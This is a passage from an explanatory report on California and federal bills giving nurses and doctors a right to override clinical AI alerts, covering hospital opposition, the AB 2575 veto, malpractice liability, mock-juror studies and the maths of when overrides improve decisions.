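Nurses argued that they already catch errors and need protection when they do. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, the president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense" for patients and said that corporations wanted machines to overrule them. Ortega emphasised that a nurse is at risk whether she overrides a system or follows it. Her employer may press her to follow an opaque system, and she may then take the blame if it was wrong. AB 2575 therefore protected reliance on an output as well as overrides.

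The Assembly privacy committee's analysis gives an example of why people need to be able to reject even an accurate model's advice. A hospital trained several models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict who was in most danger. One of the most accurate recommended treating patients with asthma outside the hospital. Those patients had died less often in the data, but only because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and gave them extra care. People discovered the problem during testing. If they hadn't, a nurse who knew about asthma could have recognized the danger without knowing anything about the model.

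The example supports a right to override, but it doesn't show that hospitals punish people for overriding. The union survey in which nurses reported needing permission is better evidence that many nurses feel constrained, though it measures their understanding of the rules, not how often employers discipline them. A law could help nurses in Beebe's position by making clear in advance whether they may override the AI.

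Unions also wanted the information that the amendments removed. The California Labor Federation, the bill's other sponsor, said clinicians cannot fully judge a tool's reliability without knowing its data and limitations. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said it was open to shorter disclosures if they helped people decide when a tool was useful.

### The case against it

The opposing coalition included the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. The medical association may have opposed a bill with a right to override AI because the bill's disclosure duties also applied to doctors' own offices. Doctors in private practice would have had to provide the information as well as receive it.

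In April, opponents mainly complained that the bill covered too much. The coalition said it would burden basic medication alerts and clinical scoring tools that had worked for years. TechNet, a technology industry group, and its allies added that the bill could apply to note-taking and scheduling software. They also objected to the ban on replacing professional judgment, because software that finds tumours on scans already does part of a radiologist's work. These objections to the early text were reasonable, and the April and June amendments largely addressed them. The legislature removed the ban, limited the bill to tools that inform clinical decisions, and exempted administrative tasks that need no professional judgment from the disclosure duties.

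The hospitals still opposed the retaliation rule. California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), a July briefing, warned that hospitals could not take corrective action if a clinician wrongly overrode an accurate safety alert and a patient was harmed. The coalition's August letter, California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), claimed that a hospital could become liable for responding to a mistaken override with discipline or peer review, in which colleagues assess a clinician's work.

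This objection rests on a real danger, since a nurse who dismisses every sepsis alert without examining the patient will sooner or later miss a case of sepsis. A hospital has to be able to stop her before that happens, and the June text would have allowed it to. The bill left intact her duties to meet the standard of care and to exercise independent professional judgment, so a hospital could have disciplined her for failing to examine her patients. It would have had trouble only if its sole complaint was that she disagreed with the software.

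The hospitals' July briefing makes the objection harder to accept, because it states that clinicians already have full authority over care decisions. If so, a rule against punishing them solely for using that authority should change little. Authority to decide is different from immunity from review, as the hospitals could answer, but the June text protected the decision without granting that immunity.

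Their argument about cost is stronger. The August letter points out that complying costs a poor hospital about as much as a rich one, so it takes a larger share of the poor hospital's budget. Filling in disclosures designed for modern AI would also waste time when the tool is an old program and half the questions don't apply. These are reasons to simplify the disclosures, but they don't justify permitting retaliation.

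### AB 1979: from a ban to reasonable steps

AB 1979, by Assembly member Mia Bonta, began as the more radical of the two bills and ended as the milder one:

- **March.** Health facilities could not use AI for activities that need a licensed professional's clinical judgment, according to the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026).
- **9 April.** They could not use AI for tasks that replace professional judgment, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).
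- **23 April.** They had to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an output, and that a professional exercised independent judgment before approving a decision based on one. This comes from the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).
- **2 July.** They had to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians keep the ability to exercise independent professional judgment when an output informs a patient's care.

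The March text would probably have banned the sepsis alert itself. California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a letter to Bonta, listed early sepsis alerts, risk scores and AI-drafted discharge instructions among the tools the bill would prohibit. The association was arguing against the bill, but its reading is plausible because assessing whether a patient has sepsis requires clinical judgment. A ban would have prevented arguments over bad alerts, but it would also have removed the good ones.

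The April versions covered how people make decisions, which is a better thing to regulate, but a hospital would have struggled to prove that it complied. When a nurse agrees with an alert, nobody can easily tell whether she thought about it first. The final wording avoids this problem by regulating the hospital's arrangements instead of the nurse's reasoning.

Bonta supported her case with a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. The result is a good reason to want independent judgment, but also a reason to doubt how much AB 1979 can achieve, since clinicians who are able to disagree with a model can still accept its errors.

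The law's other provisions are firmer. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the July text explains that health facilities may not use AI to perform, on its own, a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A hospital could not, for example, replace a nurse's assessment with one by an unlicensed assistant following an AI's instructions. Companies that offer health chatbots to consumers must also follow California's medical confidentiality law.

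Epic, Kaiser Permanente and the hospital association were still among the bill's listed opponents in July. The hospital association eventually became neutral, according to California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026). California laws signed in the autumn normally take effect on the following 1 January.

AB 1979 doesn't guarantee any clinician the final decision, although the Governor of California's press release *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents it under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The July analysis also lists no definition of "reasonable steps" among the bill's key terms. Until a regulator or court decides what the phrase requires, a hospital might argue that a button for dismissing an alert is enough, and a nurse might reply that the button is useless if pressing it leads to a disciplinary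 meeting.

### The veto

Newsom's objection to AB 2575 was about who would enforce it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he wrote in his veto message that the retaliation rule would have made the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The Labor Commissioner is a state official who mostly handles disputes over wages and the treatment of workers. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom did not discuss the liability clause in the message.

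Newsom's decisions on other health AI bills depended on how much they restricted care. He signed SB 503, which requires developers and deployers to identify, document and reduce the risk that their tools have biased effects, and requires deployers to keep monitoring the tools. He vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. He thought its restrictions were too broad, particularly for routine screening, and invited further work on the subject.

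Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pushed for, and that the two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the signings but said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare.

The veto's objection has some merit, and the amendments had strengthened it. Under the March text, the Commissioner would mainly have had to decide whether the nurse honestly judged the override appropriate, whether she acted within her scope, and whether her employer punished her for it. Officials who handle retaliation claims routinely decide similar questions about honesty and motive. Under the June text, a hospital could answer that it had punished her for failing to meet the standard of care. The Commissioner would then have to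 decide whether that was the real reason, which may be impossible without knowing whether her care was substandard. The hospitals wanted the reference to the standard of care so that they could still discipline bad practice, but it also put the clinical question to an official who isn't a clinician.

The Commissioner could have decided some cases without a clinical ruling. If the hospital had left ten similar overrides unpunished and punished only the nurse who had complained to the newspapers, the Commissioner could have found retaliation without settling the clinical question about sepsis.

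### Who else could judge?

Licensing boards are an alternative, since they already decide whether doctors and nurses have met professional standards. AB 1979 relies on them in part, because a physician who breaks it answers to the Medical Board or its counterpart for osteopathic doctors. But a nursing board exists to discipline nurses and has no power to make a hospital return a nurse's pay. A nurse may also be reluctant to ask for help from the body that can take away her licence. If the board concluded that her override was careless, she might end up worse off than if she had accepted the suspension.

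The state's Department of Public Health licenses and inspects hospitals, so it has both clinical knowledge and power over the employer. The June text of AB 2575 gave it the job of enforcing the disclosure duties in hospitals. It would be a natural choice for deciding whether a hospital's override policy is safe, but it has less experience deciding why a manager disciplined a particular employee.

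In every malpractice trial, courts decide what the standard of care required, with the help of expert witnesses. Courts can also award back pay, but they are slow and expensive. A week's suspension is seldom worth a lawsuit unless the law adds damages and legal costs to the award, as the federal bill does.

Another option is peer review. In Texas, a nurse who believes an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor", and a committee made up mostly of nurses then reviews her objection. The reviewers understand nursing, but they usually belong to her employer's organisation, so a nurse who distrusts her employer may distrust them too.

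The most promising arrangement is for one body to judge the override and another to judge the hospital's motive. American airline workers already have something similar. When a mechanic says an airline punished him for reporting a dangerous aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration investigates the aircraft and the Department of Labor investigates the punishment. For an AI override, a panel of practising clinicians could give the Labor Commissioner a written opinion on whether the override was within the range of acceptable practice. The Commissioner would then decide why the hospital acted against the nurse. The panel should work from what the nurse knew at the time, without being told what happened to the patient, because people judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly.

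The federal bill makes the health and labor departments consult each other when they write regulations, but not when they decide an individual complaint. A complaint under the bill would require a clinical opinion less often than one under AB 2575 would have, because the bill's test depends on the clinician's own judgment.

### One nurse and one rejected alert

Suppose software in a California hospital flags a man recovering from surgery for possible sepsis. The protocol calls for blood tests. His nurse finds that he is alert, has no fever, and has just finished a tiring session with a physiotherapist, which explains his fast heart rate. She dismisses the alert and skips the tests, but forgets to record her reason. He turns out to be fine. The hospital suspends her for a week without pay, citing both the override and the missing note.

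| | What could she learn about the tool? | Was the suspension lawful? | Where could she go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right to Override Act** | Its data, development and limitations, through training | Probably not, unless the hospital proves it would have suspended her for the missing note alone | The Department of Labor or a federal court, which could award back pay and damages |
| **AB 2575, early April** | Written details, including the tool's inputs and her right to override | Not if the hospital acted because of an override that she judged appropriate, though the bill had no clear rule for mixed reasons | The Labor Commissioner |
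| **AB 2575, June** | A summary of the tool, if she asked | Possibly, because the override was not the only reason | The Labor Commissioner |
| **AB 1979, as signed** | Nothing specific | The law has no express rule, but she could argue that the hospital failed to take reasonable steps to preserve her judgment | The hospital's regulator, which could act against the hospital but would not obviously restore her pay |

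The federal bill would give her by far the most protection. Her missing note would hardly matter unless the hospital routinely suspended nurses for missing notes. Under the June version of AB 2575, the missing note might defeat her claim, even if no manager would have noticed it without the override. AB 1979, the only one of these bills to become law, gives her an argument about the hospital's arrangements but no specific remedy for what happened to her. She might do better under California's older anti-retaliation law if she had also complained about the quality of care.

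Suppose instead that she was wrong, and the man did have sepsis and spent three days in intensive care. Under the federal bill, the hospital still could not punish her for the override itself, provided that she had honestly judged it appropriate and stayed within her scope. It could try to show that it was punishing her for something else, such as failing to take his temperature. The man could sue her for negligence. The California hospitals feared something close to this, and their description fits the federal bill better than the June text of AB 2575, which would have let the hospital discipline her if her examination fell below the standard of care.

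A right to override should protect some mistakes, because a nurse who is protected only when she turns out to be right will follow the alert whenever she is unsure. It need not protect careless mistakes, so the federal test would be better if it required her judgment to be reasonable as well as honest, although someone with clinical knowledge would then have to decide what was reasonable.

AB 1979 has an advantage over the federal bill when a nurse accepts the alert but objects to the treatment, as Hart did. Its duty applies whenever an output "informs" a patient's care, whether or not the nurse contradicted the software. A California nurse who refused to give two litres of fluid to a dialysis patient could argue that the hospital had left her no room for professional judgment between the alert and the treatment. Under the federal bill, she would first have to show that refusing the fluid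 counted as an override.

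## Who is blamed when a clinician follows or rejects an AI?

Even if a clinician has a legal right to override AI, a patient can sue her for rejecting a correct alert or following a wrong one. The hospital and the developer may both have reason to blame her. In experiments, mock jurors have been harder on doctors who missed something an AI tool had found. This gives doctors a reason to follow a tool even when they doubt it.

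### How negligence law applies to AI

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused her injury. According to *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025), a doctor who followed a medical guideline has a better defence, though not a complete one, and agreement with an AI tool could help a doctor in much the same way.

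Causation is often hard to prove. A patient with sepsis, for example, might have died even with prompt treatment. France, Italy and many American states therefore allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence, such as writing a dangerous protocol, and for that of its employees. A developer can be liable for negligence or under product liability law, which requires a defect but not proof of carelessness. Under EU law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues point out that a diagnostic tool that overlooks a tumour may not meet this definition, since it could be safe but not very good. A sepsis alert that misses 13 cases in 33 may not be defective either, especially if its developer said it would miss that many.

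### Four ways a case can go

| The clinician... | Who may be liable | What this encourages her to do |
|---|---|---|
| **follows a correct output** | Usually nobody. If the treatment that the hospital attaches to the output harms the patient, the clinician and the hospital may be. | Follow the tool |
| **follows a wrong output** | The clinician, if a careful colleague would have noticed the mistake; the hospital, as her employer or for its protocol; the developer, if the tool was defective | Check the output if she can, and otherwise follow it and share the blame |
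| **rejects a correct output** | The clinician, if a careful colleague would have acted on it, and the hospital as her employer. The developer can reply that its tool worked. | Follow the tool when unsure |
| **rejects a wrong output** | Usually nobody, because she has prevented the harm | Very little, since the law gives her no reward for being right |

Wei and colleagues turn these incentives into a simple model of a doctor using a tool that gives no reasons. In the model, *p* is the chance that the tool is right, *L* is her loss from being solely liable for rejecting a correct output, and *S* is her smaller loss from following a wrong one, when the developer may share the blame. Her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *S* if she always follows the tool and *p* × *L* if she always rejects it. Following the tool therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *L*).

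If sharing the blame halves her cost, the threshold is one third. Following a tool that is right 40% of the time would then be legally safer than rejecting it, although the patient would be better off if the doctor used her own judgment. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose care to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient.

*S* can also be small because following a wrong output does little harm, as is usual with a sepsis alert. At the rates in the Boston study, a nurse who orders blood tests for seven flagged patients will order six unnecessary ones, while a nurse who dismisses all seven alerts will miss one case of sepsis. Testing everyone is legally safer for her if her expected liability for an unnecessary test is less than a sixth of that for a missed case, which it almost certainly is. Negligence law therefore gives her a reason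 to follow even an alert that is usually wrong. This changes if the protocol requires a risky treatment, such as a large volume of fluid for a patient on dialysis.

### What mock jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of the public record, and those that go to court can take years, so researchers have tested people's reactions to invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. The verdicts depended on what the AI had found:

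| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right and are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know its error rate. A nurse who dismissed a sepsis alert would therefore want the jury to know that most such alerts are false, but she could show this only if someone had measured how often they are.

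The same group then tested whether a change in working practice would help. The 282 participants in the new study read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI finding of a brain bleed, after which the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. The radiologist had read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice.

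The study's design doesn't show whether the second reading itself helped or whether forming an opinion before seeing the AI's was enough. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, notes that two readings might not reduce liability when the AI also misses the problem. A second reading also takes time. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that existing incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients experience anxiety and extra tests as a result.

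Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect for a treatment decision in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They asked people to imagine a lawsuit by a woman with ovarian cancer who had been harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

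The 1,202 American participants gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who chose the standard dose with the AI's agreement and 5.03 to one who chose it against the AI's advice. For the nonstandard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's agreement thus raised the average rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor chose, while keeping to standard care raised it by 0.29 points. Even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale, so most of these doctors might not have lost their cases.

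Tacconelli and colleagues also questioned 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The physicians gave 6.03 to a colleague who accepted the AI's recommendation of standard care and 5.31 to one who rejected it. Medical training doesn't seem to remove the preference for agreeing with AI. The study's data are from 2023 and 2024, but its American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), in which 2,000 American adults judged the same case.

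Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI. The same results are less encouraging for clinicians who want to challenge it. All of these experiments suggest that a doctor whose patient comes to harm is better off if the AI agreed with her. The percentages don't predict verdicts, though, because real jurors hear rival experts and deliberate.

### Blaming the clinician for not overriding

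Suppose a developer knows that its sepsis alert performs badly for dialysis patients and doesn't say so. A hospital attaches a fluid order to the alert, a nurse gives the fluids, and the patient's lungs fill with liquid. The patient sues everyone involved, and the developer argues that the nurse could see the dialysis catheter and should have refused. It says her failure to override the alert was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between an earlier mistake and the harm. If the court agrees, the developer pays nothing, even though its silence contributed to the injury.

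Courts generally reserve this defence for events that the earlier party couldn't reasonably have foreseen. A developer can easily foresee that a nurse under pressure might follow an alert, and FDA guidance warns of automation bias, so the developer's argument should often fail.

A legal right to override could make the argument more persuasive. If nurses need a physician's permission to depart from the protocol, it is hard to claim that this nurse was free to stop the fluids. Once the law lets her override, and the hospital has trained her to do it and promised not to punish her, a defendant can present her compliance as her own choice. A jury might overlook that the right gives her neither more time nor the information the developer did not disclose.

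Blaming the clinician helps the developer more than the hospital. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. A hospital that blames its own nurse may therefore still have to pay for her mistake. It has more to gain from blaming a doctor working there as an independent contractor.

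### California's two rules on shifting blame

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from avoiding blame by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument, but Air Canada had tried a similar one in British Columbia. When its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that didn't exist, the airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity". A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

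AB 316 stops a company from blaming the AI, but the company can still blame the person who used it. AB 2575, in the final text on GovBuddy, would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the system was a superseding cause.

Defendants could still have presented evidence of comparative fault, which is how a jury divides responsibility among several parties. Suppose the jury in the dialysis case puts 50% of the fault on the hospital, 30% on the developer and 20% on the nurse. Under AB 2575, the developer could have argued that its share should be only 10% and the nurse's 40%, but not that her mistake, however serious, reduced its share to nothing.

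The bill also let defendants dispute causation and foreseeability in other ways, so a developer could have used much of the same evidence in those arguments. Since courts should often reject the superseding-cause defence in these cases anyway, the clause would probably have changed few verdicts. It would have been more useful in settlement talks, where a patient who fears losing completely might accept less money.

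Late amendments to the clause let defendants show in their defense that they had taken reasonable precautions, including clear disclaimers about the tool's risks and limitations. But the bill referred to disclaimers given to the hospital, clinic or doctor's office, and no longer required anyone to pass such information on to staff. So the developer in the dialysis case might have defended itself with a warning the nurse had never seen.

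Another change helped doctors in private practice. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, an early version of the bill applied to anyone who "used" AI, which would have covered a doctor whose nurse failed to catch an error. The final text exempted malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

The California Nurses Association (2026) supported the clause, arguing that developers and hospitals can avoid liability by shifting responsibility to the human "in the loop". In its June letter, the opposing coalition said that the bill would create "perverse liability incentives" but didn't explain how this clause would do so (California Hospital Association, 2026). It also said that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility" at every stage of care. The hospitals meant this as reassurance, but it is also a starting point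 for arguing that the clinician should take the blame. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the clause did not become law.

### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks". A clinician whom a company adds as the final check on its AI may draw liability away from everyone else, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine's other components, even if the choices that led to the harm were out of her control. In the dialysis case, the nurse didn't train the model, choose the threshold or write the fluid order.

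The researcher Madeleine Elish had earlier used the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term covers harm to reputation as well as financial loss, so it would apply to a nurse whose colleagues blame her for an injury even if her employer pays the damages.

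Lawton and colleagues' warning draws on British research in which clinicians held simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth, with actors as patients. Everyone agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened, though this is evidence of what people expect rather than of what courts do. A doctor interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) similarly said of prescribing with AI that "it's still 100% on me". But in a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

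Nguyen and colleagues tested where blame goes when people can't assign it to a machine. They gave 199 Americans scenarios in which generative AI had contributed to harm, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of participants put some fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked for a new division.

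One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company had taken on its AI's share, it would have had 55%. Instead, the participant reduced the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of these participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but after allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 27% of the answers.

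In a hospital, the user would be the clinician and the victim would be the patient. But the scenarios involved events such as a fake kidnapping and lost business data, and none of the users was a nurse following her employer's protocol. Jurors might blame her less, or they might expect more of a trained professional.

### Does responsibility keep clinicians careful?

The main argument for leaving final responsibility with clinicians is that people check things more carefully when they must answer for mistakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee made the general point that immunity from liability discourages careful planning. A doctor who knew the developer would pay for every wrong diagnosis would have less reason to question the AI's diagnoses.

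Wei and colleagues accept this argument for a tool whose explanations are good enough for a doctor to assess its output as she would a colleague's opinion. They would hold her fully liable both for following such a tool when it is wrong and for rejecting it when it is right. In their model, checking each output then reduces her liability if she is diligent enough; otherwise, she would do better to agree every time. If the tool's explanations are perfect, she needs to be at least 50% as diligent as an ideal doctor. If the tool is right 70% of the time and its explanations are half as good, she needs to be about 81% as diligent.

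Wei and colleagues derived these percentages from assumptions about how well doctors detect errors rather than measuring them. But they are right that liability can make a clinician more careful only if being careful would reveal the mistake. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but a nurse who sees only a sepsis score may have nothing to check it against except the patient. Making her solely liable would encourage her to protect herself by ordering more tests.

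Holding clinicians solely liable also gives a hospital less reason to fix a bad threshold and a developer less reason to disclose that its tool fails for dialysis patients. Critics of liability sinks can object without asking for immunity for clinicians. They can accept that a nurse should answer for failing to examine her patient, but not that she should answer for the fluid order as well.

### Who should pay instead?

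One option is to divide liability by fault. Colorado adopted a law in 2026 that does this for developers and deployers, but only in discrimination claims involving certain automated decisions. This is fair in principle, because each party pays for what it did wrong. In practice, the patient has to prove several parties' mistakes, including some inside software she can't inspect, and loses part of her compensation if one party can't pay.

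Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The patient could then collect full compensation from any one of them, who would have to recover the others' shares from them. This protects patients well, but because the rule covers those who "use" AI, an independent doctor who was 5% at fault could have to pay the full amount if the developer had gone bankrupt. Limiting the rule to developers and hospitals would avoid this.

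Another option is enterprise liability, under which the hospital would pay for negligent care on its premises even if the clinician was not its employee. The patient would have one defendant to sue, and the hospital could recover money from the developer under their contract. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the related idea of treating an AI system like an employee, so that its share of the fault goes to the organisation that deployed it. That would stop a company from reducing its liability by replacing staff with software. Hospitals choose the tools, thresholds and protocols, so they are well placed to prevent many of these injuries. But a small hospital might struggle to get a large supplier to reimburse it.

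The EU puts more of the cost on developers. Its revised product liability rules apply to products released from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software, and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 cases under the old rules in 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016, partly because technical cases were so expensive to bring. The new presumption should help, but a patient harmed by a tool that performed as advertised may still have no claim. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

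Moving liability from clinicians to hospitals could also make it harder for clinicians to challenge AI. A hospital that pays for every mistaken override has a financial reason to discourage overrides, particularly if jurors punish disagreement with AI as severely as they do in the experiments. Enterprise liability would therefore work better with a rule against retaliation, so that hospitals have to reduce their costs by improving their tools and protocols rather than by pressing nurses to obey them.

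## How often do clinicians challenge AI, and are they right to?

A hospital that discourages overrides may be preventing clinicians' mistakes or stopping them from correcting the AI's. To find out which, it needs to know how often clinicians reject the AI's outputs, how often they are right to, and whether patients do better as a result. The override rate is the easiest of these to measure but the least informative. If nurses dismiss 90% of a tool's alerts, the tool may be poor or the nurses may be careless. Even a correct override may make no difference to the patient, for instance if a pharmacist would have caught the error an hour later.

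### Medication alerts

Most research on overrides concerns an older technology, warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug that could interact with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The studies' reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, checked patients' records against guidelines and judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. They usually agreed with overrides of allergy alerts, but accepted only 14% to 57% of overrides of warnings about prescribing for older patients. Doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

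*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% of them appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

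Clinicians can also be wrong to follow an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 were clinically relevant. Doctors had followed 182, so at least 154 of the alerts they followed were irrelevant.

Override rates for medication alerts are a poor guide to newer AI. A medication alert interrupts a decision the doctor has already made, so she overrides it by carrying on, whereas a diagnostic tool may show its answer before she has one of her own. A drug interaction warning is also based on a rule she can check against what she knows about the patient, while a learned model's score gives her much less to check. Because so many medication alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides most of them will often be right, but she has far fewer chances to improve on a tool that is right 95% of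 the time. Sepsis alerts are closer to medication alerts in this respect, since most are false.

### Between accepting and rejecting

An override rate also counts every output as either accepted or rejected. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found that clinicians' treatment decisions often fit neither category. They built a display for the AI Clinician, a well-known research model that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The model assigns each patient to one of 750 states based on their vital signs and laboratory results. It then recommends whichever of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) is associated with the best survival from that state in past records.

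Twenty-four intensive care clinicians thought aloud while they used the display to make decisions about real patients' cases. The researchers identified four patterns:

- **Ignore.** The recommendation did not affect any of the clinician's decisions.
- **Negotiate.** The clinician weighed the parts of a recommendation separately, and followed some while changing or delaying others.
- **Consider.** The clinician either deferred to the recommendation or overrode it.
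- **Rely.** The clinician accepted at least part of the recommendation in every decision.

Clinicians often followed part of the AI's recommendation rather than accepting or rejecting all of it. For example, if the model recommends a vasopressor and a litre of fluid, a doctor might give the vasopressor but only half the fluid. If the log's only options are "accepted" and "overridden", either entry would misrepresent her decision. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it.

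The study can't show whether the clinicians were right to negotiate, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared on a different treatment. Researchers had tested the model only on past records, and its recommendations often differ from what intensive care doctors think best. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 25 physicians, tested eight kinds of AI information, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. The information sometimes prompted physicians to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions, effects that an override rate also wouldn't measure.

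Nurses' reports of disagreement are also hard to interpret. National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024, and half said their employer used software to score how ill patients were and predict how much nursing care they would need. Of those, 69% said the scores did not match their own assessments. In workplaces that used software to predict complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their judgment.

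The union surveyed its own members and announced the results alongside a call for an immediate pause in introducing AI to healthcare. The nurses also have an interest in staffing scores, which affect how many colleagues they work with. They may still be right, but nobody compared their assessments or the software's with an independent measure. A nurse who can't edit a score may also still be free to disregard it. According to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Using AI may have increased their trust, or nurses who already trusted it may have been more willing to use it.

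### When do overrides improve decisions?

A hospital would need to know how often a tool is right, and how often clinicians reject its right and wrong outputs. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are right, and clinicians reject 10% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They turn 80 right decisions into wrong ones and 100 wrong decisions into right ones. That leaves 820 right decisions, 20 more than if they had always followed the tool.

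Now suppose the developer improves the tool so that 950 outputs are right, and the clinicians behave as before:

| | Tool right 800 times | Tool right 950 times |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 100 | 25 |
| Override rate | 18% | 12% |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 56% | 21% |
| Decisions that end right | 820 | 880 |

Patients are better off with the improved tool, but the overrides now do more harm than good, because always following the tool would have produced 950 right decisions, more than were made with the overrides. A manager could not tell this from the override rate alone, which fell from 18% to 12%.

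The general rule takes a little algebra. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *d* the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject, and *f* the share of right outputs that they reject. The decisions that end right are the right outputs they accept, *a*(1 − *f*), plus the wrong outputs they reject, (1 − *a*)*d*. If they always followed the tool, the share would be *a*. Overrides therefore improve on the tool when

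*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d* > *a*,

which simplifies to

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*.

The left side is the share of all decisions that overrides correct, and the right side is the share they make wrong. With *d* at 50% and *f* at 10%, overrides help only if the tool is less than about 83% accurate. With the 95% accurate tool, clinicians who still caught half its errors would have to reject fewer than 2.6% of its correct outputs for overrides to help.

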